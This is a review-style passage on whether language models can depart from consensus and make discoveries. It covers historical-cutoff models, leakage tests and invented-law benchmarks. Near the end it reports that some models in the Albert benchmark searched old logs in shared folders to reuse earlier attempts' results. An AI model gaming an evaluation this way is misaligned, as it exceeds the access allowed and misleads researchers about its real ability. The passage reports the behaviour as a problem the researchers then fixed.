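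ArnoldIT's *LLMs and Creativity* (2025) quotes an example from Dolan's article in which ending "The cat sat on the" with "mat" is effective but not novel, because "mat" is the most probable ending, while "red wrench" is novel but makes no sense.

The ceiling comes entirely from defining novelty as one minus effectiveness, because x(1 − x) is at most 0.25 for any x between 0 and 1. It does not depend on any property of neural networks, so it would also apply to a novelist whose words were scored by probability in the same way.

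The definition fails because probability does not measure effectiveness. Codex solved one of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues gave it at a rate of 0.005 per sample. A program that solves this problem passes every test, so it is as effective as a program can be, yet defining effectiveness as the probability of a correct answer would give it a score of 0.005. Conversely, a popular misconception can be the most probable answer to a question and still be wrong.

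The score also depends on whether it is calculated for each token or for the whole sequence. If a model writes a bland passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

| | Scored one token at a time | Scored as a whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.99997 |
| Creativity | 0.09 | 0.00003 |

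The same passage is highly effective but barely novel under one way of counting, and useless but almost perfectly novel under the other. Scoring whole texts doesn't fix the formula, because nearly every long text has a tiny probability. *Hamlet* and a page of random letters would both score close to zero.

A weaker version of Cropley's trade-off does hold. Choosing less probable tokens at random usually makes text worse, which is why Holtzman and colleagues wanted to cut off the "unreliable tail". Yang and colleagues also found that at a higher temperature, fewer of the models' answers were close to anything a person had written. But the harm comes from departing from likely text at random. When a problem is hard, a model may find a correct solution only once in 200 attempts, and the low probability of that solution doesn't make it less correct.

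### Averages and the effect of context

In *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that language models have a built-in tendency towards conventional and conservative answers because they reproduce the average output of the people who use a language. He adds that people who rely on the models may lose the habit of thinking differently.

However, sampling from a distribution differs from averaging it. In the earlier example of the bridge, a well-fitted model gives the opening date as 1912 or 1914 and almost never as 1913, the average. The diffusion model ELF does average competing words, but a model that samples one token at a time has to pick one, and each later word depends on that choice.

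Schulz's conclusion is more plausible as a description of chat assistants. In June 2024, the researcher Jeremy Howard complained that models responded to anything slightly against accepted beliefs by rehashing those beliefs (quoted in Willison, 2024). Post-training can cause this by turning a modest preference for familiar answers into near-certainty. The models Howard used are several generations old, but Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered fewer categories than GPT-4o's. That narrowness was partly due to the prompt, though, because personas widened the range.

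### The Galileo argument

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published up to then, and ask how it would respond to Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Works by Aristotle, Ptolemy and their many followers would vastly outnumber anything by Copernicus, even if his banned book were in the training data. Felin and Holweg argue that the model would call Galileo delusional, because a model's only standard of truth is how often words occur together. They argue it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, which many educated readers believed. They allow that a model might say something new by chance, and they limit their claims to the AI of their time.

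The argument leaves out the effect of context, because a model may be continuing a dissenter's text. Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* was published in 1632, so it would be in the training data. If the prompt were a page spoken by the character who defends Copernicus, an Aristotelian lecture would be a poor prediction of the next page.

Suppose that 1% of the astronomical text is Copernican. With no prompt, about one sampled text in 100 would be Copernican, rather than every text being 1% Copernican. If the prompt is an opening that is 500 times as common in Copernican texts as in the others, the odds change from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1, so the probability of a Copernican continuation is about 83%. Nine tokens are enough to do this if each is twice as likely in Copernican texts as in the others, because together they multiply the odds by 512.

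Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a similar view in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, where they describe models as working by context-directed extrapolation from training data. Felin and Holweg also note that different prompts lead to different predictions, but do not apply this to Galileo.

Context can make a known minority view probable, which refutes the claim that such views are too improbable for a model to produce, but two problems remain. Someone has to write the prompt, and a user who simply asked the 1633 model whether the Earth moves would probably get the majority's answer. Context would also elicit Brahe's astrology as readily as Galileo's astronomy, so the ability to produce minority views on request doesn't help decide which ones deserve attention.

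Felin and Holweg's strongest point is therefore about telling good ideas from bad ones, but they go too far in saying that frequency is a model's only guide to truth. A model that has learned addition gives correct sums that appear in no corpus. The texts available in 1633 also contained measurements and calculations as well as opinions. Kepler's planetary tables of 1627, which he calculated using orbits around the Sun, were more accurate than the older ones. A model that had to predict dated observations of the planets would make smaller errors if it used Kepler's method, even if few books recommended it.

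Even so, this evidence could not have settled the dispute. In Brahe's own system, the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth. With Kepler's orbits, that system predicts the same positions in the sky as one in which the Earth moves. Vatican Observatory's *Galileo condemned by AI* compares the imagined model's verdict with the Inquisition's finding that a Sun-centred system was "foolish and absurd in philosophy". Most human readers of the same books also sided against Galileo, so if the 1633 model rejected him, that would be little evidence of a difference between models and people.

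### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Many of these arguments assume that a model trained on human text can at best do what the writers did. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than producing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but to predict the primes from the product, a model must factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but a model would have to work out the results in advance to predict that section perfectly.

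This shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but not that training achieves that improvement, and Yudkowsky says that models will not factor large numbers this way. The reward for predicting a surprising result can also be tiny. If predicting it saves 5 nats in a paper of 10,000 tokens, the loss falls by 0.0005 nats per token, and a model can usually gain more by getting slightly better at punctuation.

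In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on records of chess games by players below a rating limit. When sampled at a low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played better than anyone in their training data.

The mechanism is a majority vote. Suppose that in a certain position 40% of the players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different mistakes. The model learns these frequencies. Lowering the temperature then favours the most common move:

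| Temperature | Best move, when the mistakes differ | Best move, when everyone else makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The middle column shows how a model can beat every individual player. Each player makes mistakes, but if different players make different ones, the mistakes cancel out. This requires variety among the players. Zhang and colleagues found that the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating, which they attributed to less diverse training data.

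When most players share a mistake, as in the last column, a low temperature removes the correct minority move. The same procedure would have made a model trained on the writing of 1633 more firmly geocentric. The chess result shows that a model can exceed its sources, but it does not show that a model can depart from consensus, because the model improved by following the consensus more consistently than any of the players did.

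### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Majority votes and well-chosen prompts work only if the right answer is already somewhere in the training text. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the greatest discoveries begin with assumptions absent from that text. He builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which relate a rule (all the beans in a bag are white), a case (a handful came from the bag) and a result (the handful is white) in different ways.

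- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, and it is the only kind that guarantees truth.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule.
- Abduction goes from the rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain it. Zahavy also includes inventing a new rule.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

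His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fit the data well. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass, on which gravity acts. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and would probably have added the planet instead of revising the theory's account of space and time. Induction therefore cannot explain the discovery, and neither can deduction, because it starts from axioms and does not supply them.

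Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations but discarded them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

Zahavy thinks a language model could not produce the equivalence principle, which states that the local effects of uniform gravity are the same as those of uniform acceleration. Einstein reached it by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would not feel any gravity. Zahavy also describes a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Following the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, he calls this kind of reasoning manipulative abduction, or thinking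 by doing. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, and rules out only this harder kind.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes world models, which are learned simulations of a physical environment. The system must be able to intervene, for example by cutting the elevator's cable, and observe what happens. Google DeepMind's Genie is an early model of this kind. A video generator is not enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training data. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

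The argument about missing error signals explains why a program that fits curves to data would have kept Newton's theory. It is less clear that the argument applies to a program that writes text, because such a program can propose an idea without first finding an error in its predictions. The literature of 1907 also contained reasons to look for a new theory of gravity. Zahavy himself says that Einstein's motive was the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's electromagnetism, which works through fields. He thinks an AI system could find such conflicts between established theories by searching the literature.

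The remedy, a learned simulator, may also fail to supply Einstein's crucial step. Newton's laws already imply that objects in an accelerating box seem to fall at the same rate, so a simulator that had learned ordinary mechanics would show this. Einstein assumed that the equivalence holds for all of physics, including light and clocks, and so predicted that gravity bends light. A simulator trained on everyday scenes would have no information about whether the equivalence extends that far.

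### Discoveries without a body

Several replies accept that abduction matters but deny that it requires a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent's symbols must be connected to a world, but that a digital environment could provide this connection. If they are right, a physical simulation is one of several ways to provide it.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, focuses on a kind of discovery he calls identity abduction, which means proposing that two structures from separate fields are the same object and stating exactly how their parts correspond. Farmer argues that a good diagram can reveal such a match to a viewer with no bodily experience, because fields that share no useful vocabulary often draw the same mathematics in the same way. In his example, a model given a figure from a theory of gravitational waves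 proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. The model then verified the match.

One genuine case refutes a universal "cannot", which is all Farmer claims. He proposes a benchmark to measure how often models can do this. A defender of Zahavy could reply that the model connected two known mathematical structures and did not invent an axiom. But Balani and Panda (2026) point out in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that the equivalence principle may itself be a discovery of this type, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same thing.

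Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who pointed out that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle called the graviton, and reached the same equations largely by deduction, so imagining a fall is not logically necessary to reach the theory. But Feynman used quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1907, and he already knew what equations to expect.

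Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, an idea that no bodily sensation suggested. They say that Planck was responding to a contradiction within classical physics, which predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and that there were no data to compress. That history is doubtful, because in October 1900 Planck fitted a formula to new measurements of infrared radiation and only afterwards looked for assumptions from which he could derive it. His case still counts against the claim that such a discovery requires a body, but induction played a larger part in it than either Zahavy or Balani and Panda would allow.

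One argument for doubting that language models can depart far from consensus is that a system abandons a rule only when being wrong has physical consequences for it, and a model with fixed weights faces none. The evidence cited is that the entropy of a model's outputs hardly changed as tasks became harder, although accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests that the model's uncertainty did not reflect how often it was wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model could not revise a rule. The argument also applies only to models that have stopped learning, since in reinforcement learning a wrong answer changes the weights.

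### A test of overriding the default answer

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests whether models can give up their natural answer when the stated conditions rule it out. In the basic puzzle, a hidden set lies between two known sets of one element each, and a rule maps the hidden set to itself. Applying the rule twice must return every element to where it started, and the rule must not move the element that the known data lead to. The simplest solution is a hidden set with one element.

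Shi and colleagues then require that the rule move something and that the hidden set have at most three elements. One element has to stay put, so in a set of two the other would have nothing to swap with. The only remaining solution has three elements, one of which stays put while the other two swap. The prompts present the puzzle through a cover story with invented words, and longer puzzles link several hidden sets in a chain.

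Without the two conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the simplest solution in 106 of 108 trials. With the conditions, they gave the correct solution in 159 of 162. Random guessing among the possible answers would succeed about 13% of the time on the easiest puzzle and less than once in a million attempts on the hardest.

The 14 models gave the excluded default solution only once in 13,300 answers, but many of their other answers were wrong or unfinished. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Four of the reasoning models often reached their 12,000-token limit, and raising it to 18,000 increased their correct answers from 177 to 353 out of 432.

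These results count against the idea that a strong default prevents a model from giving any other answer. They are weaker evidence about scientific revolutions, because Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to find both, a step the researchers leave for later work. A simple program can also solve the smaller puzzles by trying every possibility. The default in this test is the simplest mathematical structure, not an opinion that thousands of authors have defended, so it doesn't measure resistance to consensus directly.

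### What a reliable checker adds

Felin and Holweg's concession about random flukes matters more than they suggest, because a fluke is valuable if something can recognise it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of producing a particular good idea in each sample. The chance of getting the idea at least once in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which reaches 95% at about 3 million samples. Someone who read one sample a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them all.

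Better-than-chance judgement doesn't solve this problem. If a model's own scores place the good idea above 99.9% of the others, about 3,000 worse ideas still rank higher, and a majority vote would discard it. How useful a checker is depends on how rarely it accepts a bad idea:

| Bad ideas the checker accepts | Bad ideas accepted among 3 million | Good ideas accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3 |
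| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 3 |

The checker's error rate has to be well below the frequency of the idea it is meant to find. Human reviewers are far less reliable than this, but programs that verify formal proofs are reliable enough. In October 2026, AI refuted the widely held Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that a computer could check. With such a checker, a model only has to produce a proof of an unpopular idea once, even if it would rate the idea as false or unpromising.

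Checking intermediate steps reduces the number of samples needed even further. If the one-in-a-million idea consists of two steps, each with probability one in a thousand, and the checker can confirm the first before the model tries the second, about 7,350 samples are enough for a 95% chance of completing both. Multilevel splitting estimates rare events using the same principle. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also improves programs step by step, keeping the versions that score higher, but Zahavy objects that Einstein had no score to improve.

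That is true of the equivalence principle in 1907, but general relativity had tests to pass. Einstein required it to reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and astronomers had known about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit since 1859. A checker that applied both tests would have rejected Einstein's 1913 theory, which got Mercury's orbit wrong, and accepted the one he completed in November 1915. But it would also have accepted Newton's theory with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, added, and astronomers could rule that out only by looking for Vulcan.

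## Tests of discovery with the answer withheld

Researchers can now partly build the model of 1633 that Felin and Holweg imagined. They leave a discovery, and everything written after it, out of the training data. Then they give the model the evidence that the discoverer had and see whether it reaches the same idea. An ordinary chatbot is unsuitable for testing whether a model could discover general relativity, for example, because its training data includes many accounts of the theory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a current model to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what came later, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing an investor in early 1929 might be unusually wary of shares because its training data covers the crash later that year, even if it never mentions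 the crash.

For a model trained this way, the withheld discovery is part of the missing mass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that every discovery must come from the missing mass, and that discoveries lie on a small frontier of conjectures, beyond which there are far more falsehoods. A fair test therefore has to limit the number of guesses.

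Withholding an answer makes it unfamiliar to the model, but the answer may not contradict the texts the model was trained on. General relativity did contradict what nearly every earlier physics text said about gravity, so a model that derived it from those texts would have departed from consensus. A model that worked out photocopying from the texts available in 1930 would have invented something without contradicting any established view.

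### The Einstein Test

A protocol from May 2026, called the Einstein Test, would work as follows:

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure. Experts then choose a historical breakthrough for it to attempt.
2. The experts collect the knowledge available before the breakthrough and exclude everything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but has no other source of knowledge.
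3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to the facts that turned out to be crucial.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts supply the results of any that were possible in the period.
5. The run ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

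The run ends at the first answer the system asserts because the judges know the correct answer. If a model could make 100 attempts, the judges could pick out the right one, acting as a perfect checker, which Einstein did not have.

The third step is harder to get right, because someone who knows that Einstein started from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass will struggle to write a neutral list of the puzzles of 1907. The protocol also does not specify how much time a system gets or how many discoveries it has to reproduce.

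Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler version in February 2026, in which researchers would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this "would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

This cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make the jump to new axioms. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model that had read the German physics journals up to 1911 would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks it could not produce. The remaining work was mostly derivation, which Zahavy concedes a current model could plausibly manage. A test of the jump itself would need training text that stops before the end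 of 1907.

### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Four of them are:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

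Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the test. Hla gave the model observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers failed. They tended to imitate the wording of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. Hla saw glimpses of the later ideas but judged the model too small to reason.

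The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a vast number of independent pulses in the ether, so the model may have applied a published account of one kind of radiation to another. Einstein's 1905 proposal also tied the energy of each quantum to the frequency of the light, which accounted for the photoelectric effect. Zhang Jiaxin gives examples of the model's answers but no success rate, and one near miss among many failures could easily be luck.

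For general relativity, Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about an elevator. Even a correct answer would not have tested Zahavy's claim, because the prompt had already supplied the jump. Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a second model of the same size, whose training text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before special relativity. This model is a better starting point for testing whether a model can discover special relativity, although it learned only from English books and newspapers, and Planck and Einstein published mainly in German.

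The largest of the four models is talkie-1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions and ideas from after its cutoff. Their examples are a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. None would strongly test whether a model can depart from consensus, because each added something new without overturning what most people in the field believed.

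Their first results come from a more modest task, in which models trained on text from before 1931 were given a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on web text, but slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

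Levine and colleagues point out that this small change suggests some grasp of inverse operations. It also shows that a model can write correct text in a language absent from its corpus. But people in 1930 had no views about Python for the model to contradict, so the test only measures how it handles unfamiliar material.

### How later text gets in

If any account of a discovery remains in the training data, the model may be repeating it, and the test will overstate the model's inventiveness. Even a very good filter can let a lot through. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's corpus came from text written after its cutoff date, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 25 books.

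Levine and colleagues list several ways that later text can get into the training data, including modern documents with the wrong date and old ones with a later introduction or footnotes. They trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases and removed those documents, but some later text remained. When they asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

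Library catalogue dates can also be misleading. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their main source dated some journals and series by the year they began publication, so a volume from the 1960s could pass a filter for 1913. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated volumes.

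Post-training can also introduce modern influences, because developers usually rely on current models to write or grade the example conversations. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie responded in modern-style lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter: they built every answer in TypewriterLM's instruction data from a pre-1913 document, using only words from that document and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

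### Measuring leakage

One way to measure leakage is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to descriptions of events from before and after its cutoff. Researchers divide the model's log loss on each description by the description's length to get bits per byte. An increase of 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a million times less probable.

Across nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature on historical anniversaries, talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found the same general pattern for TypewriterLM and other historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise stayed nearly flat for their control, Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training text covers the whole period, so later events being harder to describe does not alone explain the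 rise in the historical models.

The rise shows that a model knows much less about the period after its cutoff, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few that leaked. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model whether it knew about an event, what it was and when it happened. A modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, judged the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard dropped the requirement for the year. For the chat versions, the results were:

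| | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low figures for later events could understate leakage, because the models also fail to recall most events from before their cutoffs. Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM recalled about one in 16 earlier events and one of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 16 would have leaked. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an event from before the cutoff. The strict test found no leakage in talkie, although its builders had already shown that it knew about things that happened after 1930.

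A few leaked pages might also matter more in a discovery test than in a recall test. Calderon and colleagues found that models often completed the passage in which they had learned a fact but could not answer a question about it without that context. A prompt that sets out the evidence for a discovery resembles textbook explanations of it, so the model could recall text that it would not recall when quizzed about historical events. To rule this out, researchers would have to search the corpus for the discovery's terms and formulas.

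### Small corpora and weak models

The small amount of surviving text biases the tests in the opposite direction. A model with little training data may fail to make a discovery because it is weak at everything, including reasoning about things it has read. An earlier cutoff makes this worse by shrinking the corpus.

GPT-1900 was unlikely to discover relativity, because its base model does no better than chance on school science. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence about what language models can do in principle. Luo and colleagues gave several historical models the harder set of questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. GPT-1900's base model scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%.

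Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern language. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and removed questions that needed modern knowledge. They then had Claude rewrite a set of the remaining questions in the prose of around 1800:

| | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
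| talkie-1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

With the old wording, talkie nearly matches the modern model, Qwen3-4B, but talkie has more than three times as many parameters. The two smaller historical models are still far behind.

Old text is also hard to transcribe by machine. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, so reducing the bias from scanning errors can increase the bias from modern knowledge.

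The corpora may also lack the evidence that the discoverer had. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. Books supply nearly all the rest, and some of them are about science, but a physicist in 1913 would have read a very different selection.

Levine and colleagues trained a modern counterpart to talkie on web text to separate the effect of talkie's old text from the effect of model size. According to talkie-lm, the builders' page of released models, the counterpart has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. Talkie does worse on average on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on basic language and number tasks.

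The twin could make a failed discovery test easier to interpret. Suppose talkie could not derive a theory from the evidence. If the twin, whose training text probably covers the theory, could not even follow the derivation, the task would be too hard for any model of this size and kind. Talkie's failure would then not show whether a model can go beyond its training text.

Larger historical models would help more. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level model for that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of this type. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6, while Gemini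 3.7 Flash, a current model, scored 98.2. Talkie's base model did best when models were scored on the probability they gave to authentic period answers, so it has learned how people wrote much better than what they knew.

### Disguising a known dispute

Another approach is to give a modern model a historical dispute with the names removed, so that it cannot simply look up who won. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used this approach in October with an open model of 20 billion parameters. Each question described two competing accounts of the same observations, and the model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. Three questions came from real disputes, and the researchers invented the other two.

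In one version of each question, the names were intact. In a second, the researchers replaced every identifying term but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. In a third, they removed the statistics as well. The model answered each version 12 times, with the two accounts in random order, and guessing would give 50%:

| | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
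|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging the accounts. Relativity, the one historical dispute the model still answered correctly after the disguise, supports this. It contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable even when the symbols around it are renamed. Without the relativity question, accuracy on the disguised questions with statistics was only about 35%.

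The quasicrystal dispute shows why withholding the answer matters for claims about consensus. When Dan Shechtman reported a crystal with a symmetry thought impossible in crystals in 1984, the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling insisted that it was an ordinary crystal with overlapping parts. A model that sides with Shechtman today is repeating what almost every later text says, even though it may seem to be backing a minority view. When the names were removed, the model did no better than chance.

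However, memory of history cannot explain the whole drop. The model's score on the invented disputes also fell from 83% to 25% after the renaming, even though no history book contains them. Meaningful names probably help a model understand what a theory is about, so replacing them removes that help as well as the clue to the answer. The researchers note that renaming things also lowers models' scores on school arithmetic. The 60 answers in each column come from only five questions, so they are much weaker evidence than answers about 60 separate disputes would be. The experiment shows that a model can succeed on a famous case by recognizing it, but not how well a stronger model would judge an unfamiliar one.

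### Worlds with invented laws

If researchers invent the laws themselves and keep them secret, no training text can contain the answer. They can then test the strongest current models instead of relying on weaker ones trained on old books.

Zhang Jiaxin reports a related experiment from July 2026, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics only data from many simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's laws. They wanted to see whether it would infer the law of gravity. It produced different laws for different systems, all of them wrong. The model had learned something about the orbits without finding the one rule behind them, but it could not run experiments to find where its laws failed.

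*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tests the objection that models trained on a probability distribution can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds where models can experiment, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments that a model can use to act on the world or measure it.

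Their system, Albert, gives a language model several roles. After an initial exploration, the model proposes hypotheses and experiments in one role, chooses which to test in another, and runs the experiment in a third. The cycle repeats until the model judges its theory complete or 24 hours pass. Other language models then count how many of the rules the final theory states correctly, and people check many of the results. Each model tries each world three times, and only the best run counts.

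The two newest models in the June 2026 results scored as follows:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is strong evidence against the claim that a model can only restate laws from its training data. Both models' near-complete results in the causal world support the same conclusion. Each of the other three worlds had rules that no model found.

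Taking the best of three runs gives higher scores than a typical run would. If a model found each of five rules independently with probability 0.4, it would find two per run on average, but its best of three runs would average 2.9. The scoring also ignores false rules, so a theory with three correct rules and two false ones gets the same score as one with only the three correct ones. In real science, researchers have no answer sheet and would have to spend considerable effort finding out which rules were false. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this limitation and would like to add a penalty for false rules.

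Leakage occurred even here, as some models in early runs looked through old logs left in shared folders and tried to use the results of previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated each run. They also worry that if language models help design the worlds, the models may find the rules easy to guess. They keep the rules secret to protect the test, so outsiders cannot judge how strange the rules are.

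Scores rose considerably over the six months before June, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since, so a current system could probably score higher than the published figures. Those figures don't show whether it would find the remaining rules.

Albert comes closer to testing departures from consensus than the Python task does. Its hidden laws conflict with the chemistry or physics in the training text, so a model has to give up expectations that nearly everything it has read supports. The model also has to find the conflicting evidence itself, whereas the prompts in Shi and colleagues' puzzles stated the conditions that ruled out the default answer. But the task is easier than Einstein's in 1907, because no author has argued that these invented worlds obey Earth's laws, and an experiment can quickly expose a wrong assumption.

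## What scientists' ratings and mathematical results show

Rowstron and Chadha could grade their system's theories because they had written the hidden laws themselves. Nobody knows the answers to open scientific questions, so researchers have to judge a model's ideas in some other way. Two large studies from 2026 compared models' ideas with those of working scientists, and in one the scientists also rated the ideas. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's opinion.

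### Hypotheses that predict no effect

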